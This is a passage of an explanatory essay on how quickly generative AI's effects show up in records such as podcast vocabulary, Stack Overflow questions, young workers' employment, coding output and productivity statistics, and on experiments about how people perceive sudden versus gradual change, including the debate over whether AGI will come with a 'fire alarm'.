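Writers can paste in a chatbot's words without adopting them, but people have to produce the words themselves in unscripted conversation. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found early signs that words typical of AI were becoming more common in talks at machine-learning conferences. But speakers often prepare such talks in writing, so the words may have come from a script.

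In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, since extended), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues examined more than 800,000 podcast episodes that a classifier had judged to be spontaneous. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they built a synthetic control from other words whose use had followed the same path before November 2022. This control estimates how often the word would have been used without ChatGPT.

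In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in 44% more episodes than expected between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The increase was just over 30% in education and business podcasts and 9% in a general sample, with no increase in sports podcasts. After mid-2024 its use fell, eventually to 15% below the expected level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in the general sample. By then the public had begun to see "delve" as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-4o, to free users. Other words that ChatGPT often uses, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed above their expected levels.

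Yakura and colleagues also tested whether the change dated from ChatGPT's release by repeating the analysis with every month in the data as the supposed starting point. When the 18 months after that point ended before the release, they found almost no change in the words ChatGPT favours most. The effect appeared at the actual release date and was largest with a starting point of September 2023, which suggests that the change spread over months. The researchers also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that used particular synonyms, such as "mug" for "cup". When participants described new pictures a few minutes later, they used the chatbot's synonym 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. So a chatbot can directly influence how people speak, at least briefly.

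The podcast evidence is strong on when word use changed and why, but weaker on whether the change lasted. "Delve" is also the only case in this field where the public clearly noticed a change. People then probably began to avoid the word, which would have made this sign of AI's influence disappear just as it became well known. A casual listener would have missed the other changes, because even a 50% increase in a rare word adds only a few uses over many hours of conversation.

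### Questions on Stack Overflow

The largest change is on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. In July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT's release, Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues published the first version of *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023). They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change on one site with the change on others that should have been less affected. They estimated a 16% fall in weekly posts and found that the effect was growing.

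It continued to grow. The table's counts come from the site's public database, as given in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

| Year | New questions | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,876,061 | |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | −1% over two years |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | −28% over two years |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |
| 2026, January to July | 12,322 | |

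In July 2026 users posted 1,442 questions, compared with 207,204 in the record month of March 2014. July was slightly busier than June, but one month is not enough to show that the decline has ended.

Stack Overflow's decline began before ChatGPT, but it was much slower then. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates its start to around 2014, and programmers had long complained that the site's moderators were hostile to newcomers. The number of questions fell by about 15% a year between 2020 and 2022. At that rate, there would still have been around 800,000 questions in 2025, more than seven times the actual number.

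The kinds of question that disappeared also point to AI. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, had an AI system grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions from 2020 to 2025, mostly to study the programming language Python. The share of basic questions fell from about a third before ChatGPT's release to 6.7% three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The easy questions disappeared mainly from popular topics, for which chatbots had the most training material. The mix of questions began to change faster after November 2022. Unfriendly moderators might also drive away beginners, but that would not explain the faster change. Han and colleagues also cite earlier research that found no comparable fall on Reddit, where people go more for conversation.

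Advanced questions became a larger share of all questions, but the total was shrinking. If the Python figures held for the whole site, the number of advanced questions fell from about 17,000 a month in 2022 to under 2,000 at the end of 2025. Programmers seem to have taken most of their advanced questions elsewhere too.

Unlike the changes in vocabulary, the move from Stack Overflow to AI was obvious to the programmers who made it. They had asked other people for help for a decade, now asked AI instead, and could see their colleagues doing the same. Other people were less likely to notice, because most have never visited Stack Overflow and its old answers are still online.

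### Why the breaks have no common date

These records show that generative AI has caused sharp changes in particular activities, and that researchers can sometimes detect them quickly. The first study of Stack Overflow took less than eight months, whereas economists needed about forty years to recognise the surge from electrification. Counting words or posts in a public archive is much easier than measuring a whole economy's productivity. The best evidence therefore comes from activities that leave archives. Nobody has a comparable record of private letters, conversations at home or how people make decisions.

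The changes also happened at different times. AI writing in biomedical papers began to climb in early 2023, while the effect on podcast vocabulary was strongest when measured from September of that year. Growth in press releases had levelled off by 2024, just before Stack Overflow had its steepest percentage fall. American adoption rose at a steady rate from 2024 to 2026. ChatGPT's release is a reasonable starting date for all of these changes, but the date by which things had plainly changed would differ from record to record.

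The spread across jobs is similarly uneven. In their latest results, published by Equitable Growth, Bick and colleagues found that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. They also looked at individual tasks, such as preparing reports or driving, and found that for fewer than 3% of tasks, most of the people who do the task use AI for it. About 85% of information security analysts use AI at work, compared with 5% of animal caretakers. People in those two jobs could reasonably disagree about whether working life has changed since 2022.

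## Evidence from jobs and productivity statistics

Heavy use of AI in an occupation doesn't show whether employers need more or fewer people to do the work. Employment statistics are more direct evidence of that, and productivity statistics show whether the economy produces more per hour worked. The most active dispute so far is about Americans in their early twenties.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

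In August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported that employment of young workers had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI. They used records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million people. Their update, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), follows a fixed set of firms with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees every month from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by an exposure score, which is based on ratings of how far language models could take over each occupation's tasks.

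Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure comes from comparing the two:

shortfall = 1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 19%

Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed jobs. Older workers show no such gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed jobs grew by about 10%. The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, and they did not let young workers go at a higher rate. Base pay followed much the same trend in exposed and less exposed jobs.

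Employment of young workers fell in occupations where users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude tend to hand over whole tasks, but not in those where they mainly use it as an aid. One possible reason is that AI is better at textbook knowledge than at knowledge gained through years of practice, which new graduates have little of.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread displacement. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6%, and even the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by 4%. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. The shortfall among those young workers therefore comes to roughly 1% of all jobs in the sample, which is too small to notice in total employment.

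On the simple comparison above, the shortfall grew by 15 points in the first 32 months, reaching 15% in July 2025, and by 4 points in the next 11. That is slightly slower per month, even though AI models improved a great deal in that time. The headline figure in news reports rose from 13% to 16% and then to 19%, which can look like a faster decline, but the first two figures came from a model that adjusted for changes affecting whole firms, and the third comes from the simple comparison.

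There may be early signs of a wider effect. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* reported that employment across all ages grew by 0.1% in highly exposed occupations in the year to July 2026, compared with 1.1% in the least exposed ones. A gap of one percentage point in a single reading is weak evidence.

### When the decline began

The payroll study measures changes from November 2022 because ChatGPT came out then. It does not test which date best fits the data, so it can't show that a break happened in that month. Other economists have argued for earlier dates.

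In *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet blame rising interest rates for the decline in jobs. Google sells AI, so it has a stake in the answer, but their timeline is easy to check. Job adverts for the most exposed occupations peaked in March or April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began its steepest series of rate increases in four decades. By June 2023, almost half of the decline that the first version of the payroll study reported for software engineers and customer service workers in their early twenties had already happened. OpenAI did not offer companies a version of ChatGPT with corporate data protection until that August. Cautious employers are unlikely to have reorganised their staffing around a new and unreliable chatbot within six months of its release.

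Even if employers treat all ages alike, a general hiring freeze can also look like a loss of jobs specific to young workers. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, which hires nobody for a year. Everyone gets a year older, so there are no 22-year-olds left, and the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by 25%. Each older group stays the same size because it gains as many workers from the group below as it loses.

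Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). They found that occupations exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. In the August update, the difference in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is about 18 percentage points whether or not they adjust for interest rates. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall. But their measure of rate sensitivity comes from the years before 2020 and mostly captures effects on goods industries, so it may miss what the 2022 rate increases did to office work.

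They conceded more on timing. When they adjust for changes that affect a whole firm, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and they accept that other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. AI is a more plausible cause of a decline that started in 2024, because by then firms had tools they could build into their work. A 2024 start also means that AI, if it has changed young people's job prospects at all, did not begin to do so when ChatGPT was released. They add in the update that these firm-adjusted estimates are now more sensitive to the details of the method.

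Some of the fall may also be a correction after earlier overhiring. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* shows that employment in the American technology industry expanded sharply in the early 2020s and has softened since. But excluding computer occupations barely changes the payroll results, and excluding technology firms shrinks them only slightly.

The pandemic boom reached beyond technology firms. Payroll records show that young workers in the most exposed jobs gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed jobs between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The decline had erased the earlier gain by around November 2022. A correction should have stopped there, but young workers in the most exposed jobs have since lost about 17 more points relative to those in the least exposed.

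Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the difference, from 18 points to 9, and leaves it only weakly significant. The smaller figure is the better estimate if something unrelated to AI has hurt the market for graduates. But if AI hurts graduates because it is good at what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure. The payroll records don't show which is the case.

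### Remote work

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) propose the shift to remote work, which also began in the pandemic, as a rival explanation. Beginners are harder to supervise remotely, and they learn less when they rarely sit near experienced colleagues. Employers who adopt remote work therefore have a reason to prefer people who already know the job.

Remote work and AI affect largely the same occupations. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top for exposure to both, while electricians and janitors rank near the bottom. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.77, where 1 would mean they were identical. A study that looks only at AI exposure may therefore unintentionally measure the effects of remote work.

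Lambert and Schindler tested AI exposure and remote-work exposure together, using 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Each seems to explain the fall in junior hiring when considered alone. Across firms, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure was associated with a fall of 1.6 percentage points in the junior share of new hires after 2022, and the same increase in remote-work exposure with a fall of 1.9 points. When both were included in the calculation, the fall associated with remote work was still 1.6 points, but the fall associated with AI was only 0.45 points.

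Employers that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors than employers with similar exposure that had not. The researchers had no equivalent record of which firms had adopted AI, so they could test only the remote-work explanation this directly. In simulations, errors in the AI exposure scores had to be implausibly large to hide a true AI effect.

The management scholar Peter Cappelli told Fortune (2026) that the paper measures both remote work and AI use too indirectly to establish a cause. He also doubts the AI explanation, because employers tell him that AI is mostly an excuse for cuts they wanted to make anyway.

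When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could to the payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hiring. In their own analysis, adjusting for remote work only reduced the 18-point difference to 15 points. Jobs that rank high for AI exposure but low for remote work, or the reverse, are the most useful for telling the two effects apart. Bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks, for example, are exposed to AI but mostly have to work on site. Among on-site jobs too, young workers' employment grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher.

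One team defines "junior" by age and uses payroll records, while the other defines it by the seniority of the position and uses online CVs. Until someone applies both definitions to the same records, it will be hard to say which result is right. Lambert and Schindler claim only to have shown that researchers who use exposure scores can confuse the two causes, not to have ruled out large effects of AI on jobs.

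The date of the break in their data is disputed. They describe the junior share of hiring as turning down from late 2022 in all four countries. The Harvard economist David Deming, writing in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, reads the same chart as showing a decline from early 2022, and takes this as evidence that ChatGPT cannot have started it. The two dates are less than a year apart, but whether the decline can be attributed to AI depends on which one is right.

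Figures for recent graduates as a whole suggest, though less directly, that AI is not the main cause. Their unemployment rate was 5.7%, compared with 4.1% for all workers, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). OPB also reports a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis that attributed the rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work, not AI. Employ America traces young graduates' loss of advantage in employment back to the 2010s. The Economic Policy Institute points out that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. These findings are consistent with a loss of openings in a limited set of occupations, because most young graduates work in other occupations.

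### Studies that find little or no effect

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard asked workers in Denmark whether they used AI chatbots, then linked the answers to government records of jobs and pay. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found that the effects on earnings and hours were indistinguishable from zero. Employment of young Danes in jobs exposed to AI had declined, but not because their workplaces had adopted AI.

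This design improves on exposure scores by separating people and firms that use AI from those that don't. But if the American decline due to AI began in 2024, a study that stops around the end of that year would cover only its first months. Employers might also hire fewer beginners because they expect AI to do the work soon, and a comparison of adopters with non-adopters could miss that.

American survey data give weaker results than the ADP payroll records. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, young workers' employment grew by 2.2 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024, with a margin of error of 3.3 points either way. The comparable gap in the payroll records was 13.2 points. Both sources show similar gaps of more than 20 points in professional, information and financial services. In education, health and public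 administration, however, exposed jobs did slightly worse than others in the payroll records but much better in the survey. Changes the Bureau made to its population estimates may explain some of the difference between the sources, but the 19% figure is probably too high for the country as a whole.

Unemployment differs little by exposure to AI. Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again* describes a 2025 study by EIG that used five measures of exposure. On three of them, unemployment was the same for exposed and unexposed workers, and on the other two it differed by 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points.

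### How fast the mix of occupations is changing

The Budget Lab at Yale University asks more broadly whether people are moving between occupations unusually fast. Its measure, the dissimilarity index, compares the share of workers in each occupation at two dates. It adds up the differences, ignoring whether they are gains or losses, and divides by two. Here is an invented economy with three occupations.

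| Occupation | Share at start | Share later | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerks | 30% | 26% | 4 |
| Nurses | 30% | 33% | 3 |
| Builders | 40% | 41% | 1 |

The differences add up to 8, and halving that gives an index of 4%, meaning that 4% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the original mix. Halving avoids counting each move twice, once in the occupation the worker leaves and once in the one they join.

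The Budget Lab's researchers, Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder, Joshua Kendall and Maddie Lee, used the index to compare changes in the mix of occupations since November 2022 with changes over the same number of months after the arrival of computers, which they dated to 1984, and the Internet, which they dated to 1996. In the October 2025 edition, the mix was changing only about one percentage point faster than in the early Internet years, and it had begun to shift in 2021, before ChatGPT. They concluded that the labour market had seen no discernible disruption.

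This is good evidence against a sudden upheaval in the first three years. It is less informative about young workers, because the index does not track who holds each job. If a company stops hiring programmers aged 23 and hires the same number aged 40, the index stays at zero. Even if every job in the payroll study's shortfall had moved to another occupation, the index would have risen by only about one point. The index also misses changes in what people do within an occupation, where most AI use has its first effects. Like the comparisons of adoption rates, it depends on the chosen starting years. Few offices changed much in 1984 or 1996, so a similar pace of change so far does not imply that AI's eventual effect will be small.

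### More code, few more releases

AI has improved fastest at programming, so its effects on output should appear there early. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those who began using an AI tool with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. Adding interactive coding agents brought the cumulative rise to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

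Finished releases rose much less, by about 30%, according to MIT Sloan. The gap was wider at the middle stage, where developers wrote 741% more lines of code but produced only 20% more releases, Quartz (2026) reports. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not rise.

People still had to review the code, test it and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more AI work does little to make up for limited human effort. Jones and Tonetti assume a similar value, 0.3, for tasks in general. By their formula, with an elasticity of 0.25, if writing code made up half the cost of producing software and became entirely free, output would rise by only 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)), assuming nothing else changed.

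App use did not rise, which points to a further limit, because people have only so many hours for apps. Some of the extra software may still be valuable, for example if it serves a small group well or runs inside a company and never reaches a marketplace. But these results are a strong reason not to assume that a jump in what programmers can do means a jump in what the economy produces. The effect could also be delayed. If firms find a way to automate review and testing, releases could rise quickly without any new advance in writing code.

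### The productivity J-curve

Such reorganisation takes work that national statistics mostly fail to count. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson built their theory of the productivity J-curve on this omission. Statisticians record an investment when a firm buys a machine, but when its staff spend months cleaning up data, rewriting procedures and learning new tools, the statistics include the hours and leave out the value those hours created.

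A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. For three years, ten of them prepare an AI system instead of making units. They then return to production, and the system lets the 100 workers make 106 units a year.

| Period | Units sold | Value of unrecorded work | Measured output per worker | Output per worker with that work included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
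| Years 1 to 3 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Year 4 onwards | 106 | 0 | 1.06 | 1.06 |

Measured productivity first falls by 10%, although nobody has become less productive. In year 4 it jumps by 18%, of which only 6% is a real improvement. The dip and recovery look roughly like a J when plotted over time.

The later figures overstate productivity. The firm put 30 units' worth of work into the system and now gets 6 extra units a year, a return of 20%. Because nobody recorded the system as capital, this return shows up in total factor productivity as a gain in efficiency.

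In a whole economy, firms start at different times, so the sudden jump becomes a slower rise. The dip in growth lasts only while this hidden investment is growing quickly. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used share prices to estimate how much hidden capital firms had built up around computers, and concluded that by the end of 2017 total factor productivity was about 16% higher than the official figures implied. The estimate depends on investors having valued those firms correctly.

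Under the J-curve theory, measured productivity can turn up well after the underlying change begins, so a sharp upturn could mark the end of an investment phase that had been under way for years. Optimists can also use the theory to explain any disappointing figures as the bottom of the J. To support that explanation, researchers would need separate evidence that firms are making the hidden investment.

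### Has the upturn begun?

Brynjolfsson believes that the rising part of the J-curve has started. In the *Financial Times* in February 2026, he estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average of 1.4% over the previous decade. His argument relied on a revision by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Output had apparently stayed strong, so fewer workers than previously thought must have produced it.

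Brynjolfsson's estimate shows how much new data can change such claims. He assumed that the economy had grown at an annual rate of 3.7% in the last quarter of 2025, but the first official estimate, published later the same month, was 1.4%. The lower figure reduces output at the end of the year by almost 0.6%, nearly half of the 1.3-point acceleration he was trying to explain. It reduces average output for the whole year by only about 0.15%, so his claim still holds but looks less secure.

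Quarterly figures are even less steady. US output per hour fell in the first quarter of 2025, then grew at annual rates of more than 4% in the next two, according to figures published in January 2026. A rush to import goods before new tariffs took effect had distorted the output figures early in the year, so the swing does not reflect an equally sharp change in how efficiently companies worked.

The business cycle is a second reason for doubt. American firms have been hiring and dismissing few people. If sales hold up while firms avoid hiring, output per hour rises for a while whether or not anyone uses AI. Productivity also grew strongly in 2009, in the middle of a weak decade. Such gains often stop when existing staff can't take on more work and employers have to recruit again.

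Spending on data centres also makes productivity statistics harder to interpret, because building them adds to output before the AI that will run in them has helped anyone do a job. Data centres also increase the capital behind each worker, and by a common rule of thumb, 3% more capital per hour worked raises output per hour by about 1%. Total factor productivity excludes this second effect, so it is the better series for judging whether AI has made other work more efficient. Imported chips add nothing to American output when companies buy them, so the investment boom contributes less to output than its size suggests.

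Early AI use could account for some of the growth in 2025, but the national figures alone give no reason to prefer it to these other explanations. The evidence would be more convincing if total factor productivity grew faster, with the gains concentrated in the industries that use AI most, and if that faster growth continued after hiring recovered.

### How large a break would have to be

Payroll records can show a change earliest because they arrive monthly and cover millions of people. The 18-point difference between the most and least exposed young workers has a margin of error of about 7 points. At the average pace of the decline, the gap would have passed 7 points in April 2024, about seventeen months after ChatGPT's release. The first version of the study appeared about sixteen months later. The cause of the gap is still disputed, so explaining it has taken much longer than detecting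 it.

Whether job losses from AI are visible in statistics for the whole workforce depends as much on their speed as on their size. The monthly American unemployment rate is accurate enough to show a rise of about 0.2 percentage points, or some 340,000 people. If AI put that many people out of work within a month, the rise would show up immediately, but over three years it would be indistinguishable from the effects of interest rates, trade and immigration.

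A change takes longer to confirm in productivity figures. In van Norden's simulations, an acceleration of 1.4 percentage points could be confirmed within two years slightly more than half the time. Brynjolfsson claims an acceleration of nearly that size, 1.3 points. If such an upturn began at the start of 2025, it would have roughly even odds of being confirmed by early 2027. Professional forecasters might take longer, as they were slow to recognise the acceleration of the 1990s. A gain half as large could easily go unconfirmed until 2030.

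## Would people notice? Experiments and opinion surveys

Most people judge whether society has changed by what they see at work and read in the news, without waiting for economists. Experiments suggest that people can miss real changes and also see sudden ones that never happened.

### Guessing when a process has shifted

*Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) begins with two companies that misjudged a change. In the late 1980s Xerox saw Japanese chip makers moving to X-ray manufacturing and shifted significant resources to it, but the expected revolution did not come. In the late 1970s the bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed the mountain bike as a fad. It lost its dominance of the American market and later went bankrupt.

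In a controlled experiment on such mistakes, students watched a computer draw red and blue balls. The computer started with an urn that contained mostly red balls, and before each draw it could switch permanently to one that contained mostly blue balls. The students knew the mix in each urn and the chance of a switch, but they had to work out from the balls drawn whether a switch had happened.

The correct answer comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. After a blue ball,

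new odds of a switch = old odds × (share of blue balls in the blue urn / share in the red urn)

where the old odds already include the chance of a switch just before the draw. The answer depends heavily on the set-up. In the clearest version, 90% of the balls in each urn are its main colour, so a blue ball multiplies the odds by nine. In the noisiest version the figure is 60%, and a blue ball multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The table shows the probability of a switch when every ball so far has been blue.

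| Blue balls in a row | Clear signals, 20% chance of a switch per draw | Noisy signals, 2.5% chance of a switch per draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 4% |
| 2 | 96% | 9% |
| 3 | over 99% | 16% |
| 7 | over 99% | 58% |

In one experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of each ball before they saw it. They should have predicted blue as soon as a switch to mostly blue balls was more likely than not. With clear signals and frequent switches, they waited on average until the probability of a switch was 90%. With noisy signals and rare switches, they predicted blue when that probability was only 11%.

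Both figures are close to what a couple of blue balls would justify. Allowing for one more possible switch before the next draw, two blue balls give a probability of 11% in the noisy version. In the clear version, one blue ball gives 75% and two give 97%. The students seem to have reacted to a short run of blue balls in much the same way regardless of the system that produced it. Massey and Wu call this "system neglect" because people focus on the signal and give too little weight to how reliable it is and how often real changes occur.

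The 11% figure may exaggerate the problem. In the noisy version, 40% of the balls in the red urn are blue, so a student might occasionally guess blue without believing that anything had changed. Two other experiments avoided this by asking for probabilities. In the first, students reacted too little to blue balls in 11 of 12 set-ups, and underreacted most where signals were clearest and switches most frequent. The second used only sequences for which the correct answer was about 40, 50 or 60%. Students' estimates tended to be too high when signals were noisy and switches rare, and too low when signals were clear and switches frequent. The difference between set-ups is therefore well supported, but whether people react too much or too little overall depends on the task.

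Society as a whole looks more like the noisy version, since major turning points are rare and a single news story is weak evidence of one. If people judge AI as the students judged the balls, they will tend to announce a turning point too early. Programming looks more like the clear version, because tools change often and a programmer can test a new one in an afternoon. Programmers would therefore be more likely to adapt too late than too early.

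This is only an analogy, and the professional forecasters of the 1990s don't fit it well. Productivity figures are noisy and lasting shifts in them are rare, yet the forecasters were slow to change their forecasts. They had decades of data and time to think, while each sequence in the prediction experiment lasted only ten balls. The computer also told the students how often switches occurred, which nobody knows in the case of AI.

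### Gradual change that looks sudden

In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested how people perceive gradual change. They showed nearly 800 Americans a graph covering 80 years in an invented town known for its cold winters and ice skating. Half saw the average winter temperature, and the others saw only whether the town's lake had frozen completely each year. The researchers made the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends.

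On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake graph rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, although they hadn't seen any temperatures. The effect is moderate. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the lake group would rate the impact higher than a random person from the temperature group about 61% of the time.

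In a second experiment, participants said whether they saw a changepoint in the graph. No graph contained one, because the underlying trend was steady, but 73% of the lake group and 56% of the temperature group said they saw one. The lake group also agreed more closely on the year. In both groups, people who saw a changepoint rated the impact of climate change higher than those who did not.

The question defined a changepoint rather loosely, as any point with a "pronounced deviation" from the usual pattern, so someone could reasonably have said yes because of one unusually warm winter. Both groups answered the same question, so the difference between them is stronger evidence than either percentage alone.

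Liu and colleagues think the difference comes partly from the data. When temperatures rise slowly, people can mistake each warm winter for ordinary variation. A lake either freezes or doesn't, so a few unfrozen winters close together look like the start of a lasting change. A computer model that applied Bayes' rule also dated a non-existent break with more confidence in the lake data than in the temperature data. People also care more about losing a skating season than about a fraction of a degree. To test whether this mattered, the researchers replaced "froze" and "did not freeze" with neutral labels about temperature. The labels made a difference only when the trend was faint.

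The result also held for five real lakes, though the researchers had chosen those with the strongest trends. People rated the impact at about 7.8 when they saw the freezing record and 6.7 when they saw temperatures.

Much of what people hear about AI takes a yes-or-no form. A system passes a professional exam or fails it, and a teacher can still trust homework essays or can't. Suppose an AI system's average exam score rises steadily from 40 to 60 over ten years. The pass mark is 50, and scores on individual exams usually vary by about five points either way. Its chance of passing rises from 2% to 98%, with most of that increase in the middle five years. Anyone who follows only the passes and failures would see a much sharper change than someone who follows the scores.

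Gradual improvement in a system can cause a real and sudden change in what people do, because a pass mark may decide whether a firm is allowed to use it. But different jobs have different pass marks, so many sudden changes at different times could still add up to a gradual change for society. If a system reaches the pass mark for one job this year, people in that job may feel certain that this is the turning point, while people in other occupations notice nothing.

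### The argument that there will be no fire alarm

People can also notice a change privately and say nothing. Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, starts from this point in his influential essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

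The essay relies on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

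If three students had each behaved as they would have done alone, the chance that at least one would report the smoke is

1 − (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25) = 98%

The observed rate was three groups out of eight, or 38%. With so few groups, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 76%, but even 76% is well below 98%.

Yudkowsky attributes this to embarrassment. Nobody wants to look frightened, so everyone tries to appear calm while watching the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm creates common knowledge, which means everyone knows about it and knows that everyone else does too. He points out that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false, but people leave because the alarm makes it socially safe to leave.

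He argues that AI will never provide such an alarm before AGI exists, because every sign will be open to dispute. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about computers, but they also learned that chess needed less general intelligence than many had thought. Experts tend to judge how far away AGI is by how hard their own work feels, and work at the frontier always feels hard. People far from the best research take even longer to recognize progress. Four years after the Wright brothers first flew, some respected intellectuals still said powered flight was impossible.

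Events since 2017 have partly supported him. He treated an AI that seemed smart in conversation as practically the same thing as AGI. ChatGPT seemed smart in conversation, but people still disagreed about what that meant. After it appeared, a reader asked in the comments whether AGI had arrived or the reader's impression was wrong.

But he also expected public discussion to change little until very near the end, and that looks less accurate. So many Nobel laureates signed the economists' statement of July 2026 that signing it was hardly embarrassing. No single event had made signing acceptable, which fits his best-known critic's view better.

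### Katja Grace's reply

Grace (2021), a researcher who studies the future of AI, accepts that embarrassment makes people less cautious but disputes that an alarm is the usual remedy. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people who sat with actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm also rang. In another film, people who heard an alarm mostly waited for instructions and left readily when someone in a safety vest told them to go. These films are anecdotes and don't measure how often people report smoke, but they show that an alarm by itself is not always enough.

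She thinks real fire alarms work in several ways. They wake people who are asleep, make an unbearable noise, and, in schools and universities, signal that someone in authority will be annoyed if you stay. They also give people a reason to leave that doesn't depend on their own judgement. A commenter on the original essay adds that schools train children to obey fire alarms, so part of their effect comes from practice.

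Concern about a danger usually builds in steps, according to Grace. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another goes to look, and each makes it a little easier for the next person to speak up. Worry about the ozone layer began with a small group of researchers. An official American scientific report supported them in 1976, and national bans on the chemicals responsible followed. Concern about climate change and Covid also grew without a single moment that convinced everyone.

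The two writers partly disagree about why the students stayed in the smoke. If the students were afraid of looking foolish, they might have recognised the danger without showing it. But Latané and Darley favoured a different explanation, that other people's calm persuades us there is no danger. Students who stayed tended to say that the smoke probably wasn't smoke. The difference matters for AI because embarrassed people would reveal what they had noticed in an anonymous survey, while people reassured by others would sincerely answer that little had changed.

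The experiment applies only partly to a slow social change. Its participants had minutes to decide and said little to one another, whereas people have discussed AI for years and can look up what others think. Participants also risked looking foolish only if they overreacted, but someone can feel foolish for exaggerating AI's effects in one office and for doubting them in another. People who talk mostly to their own colleagues could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same change.

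The essay is also about warning of a change before it happens, which is a different problem from recognising one that has already happened. Most of the world had no warning of atomic weapons but learned about them at once from the headlines about Hiroshima. If AI's effects were as sudden and visible, people would notice them without an alarm. The smoke experiment is more relevant to a gradual change, in which each month looks much like the last and nobody is sure whether others have noticed anything.

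### Personal change and beliefs about society

Surveys can overcome some of this silence because people answer privately. The most common questions are about use, and the Pew and Gallup polls of February 2026 found that many people who used AI did not use it every day. But usage figures can overstate or understate how many lives AI has changed. Someone can use a chatbot every day to tidy up emails and feel that nothing is different, while an illustrator who never uses one may have lost half her clients to AI.

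The polling company Ipsos asks people more directly whether AI has profoundly changed their daily life in recent years, and whether it will in the next few. Repeating the questions lets researchers look for a trend, but the answers are easy to misread because "recent years" covers a different period in each survey.

An invented example shows the problem. AI profoundly changes the lives of a different 10% of the population each year from 2023 to 2028, and then affects nobody new. The changes are permanent, and everyone accurately answers survey questions about the past four years and the next four.

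| End of year | Lives changed so far | "Has changed my life in the past four years" | "Will change my life in the next four years" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 2024 | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 2026 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
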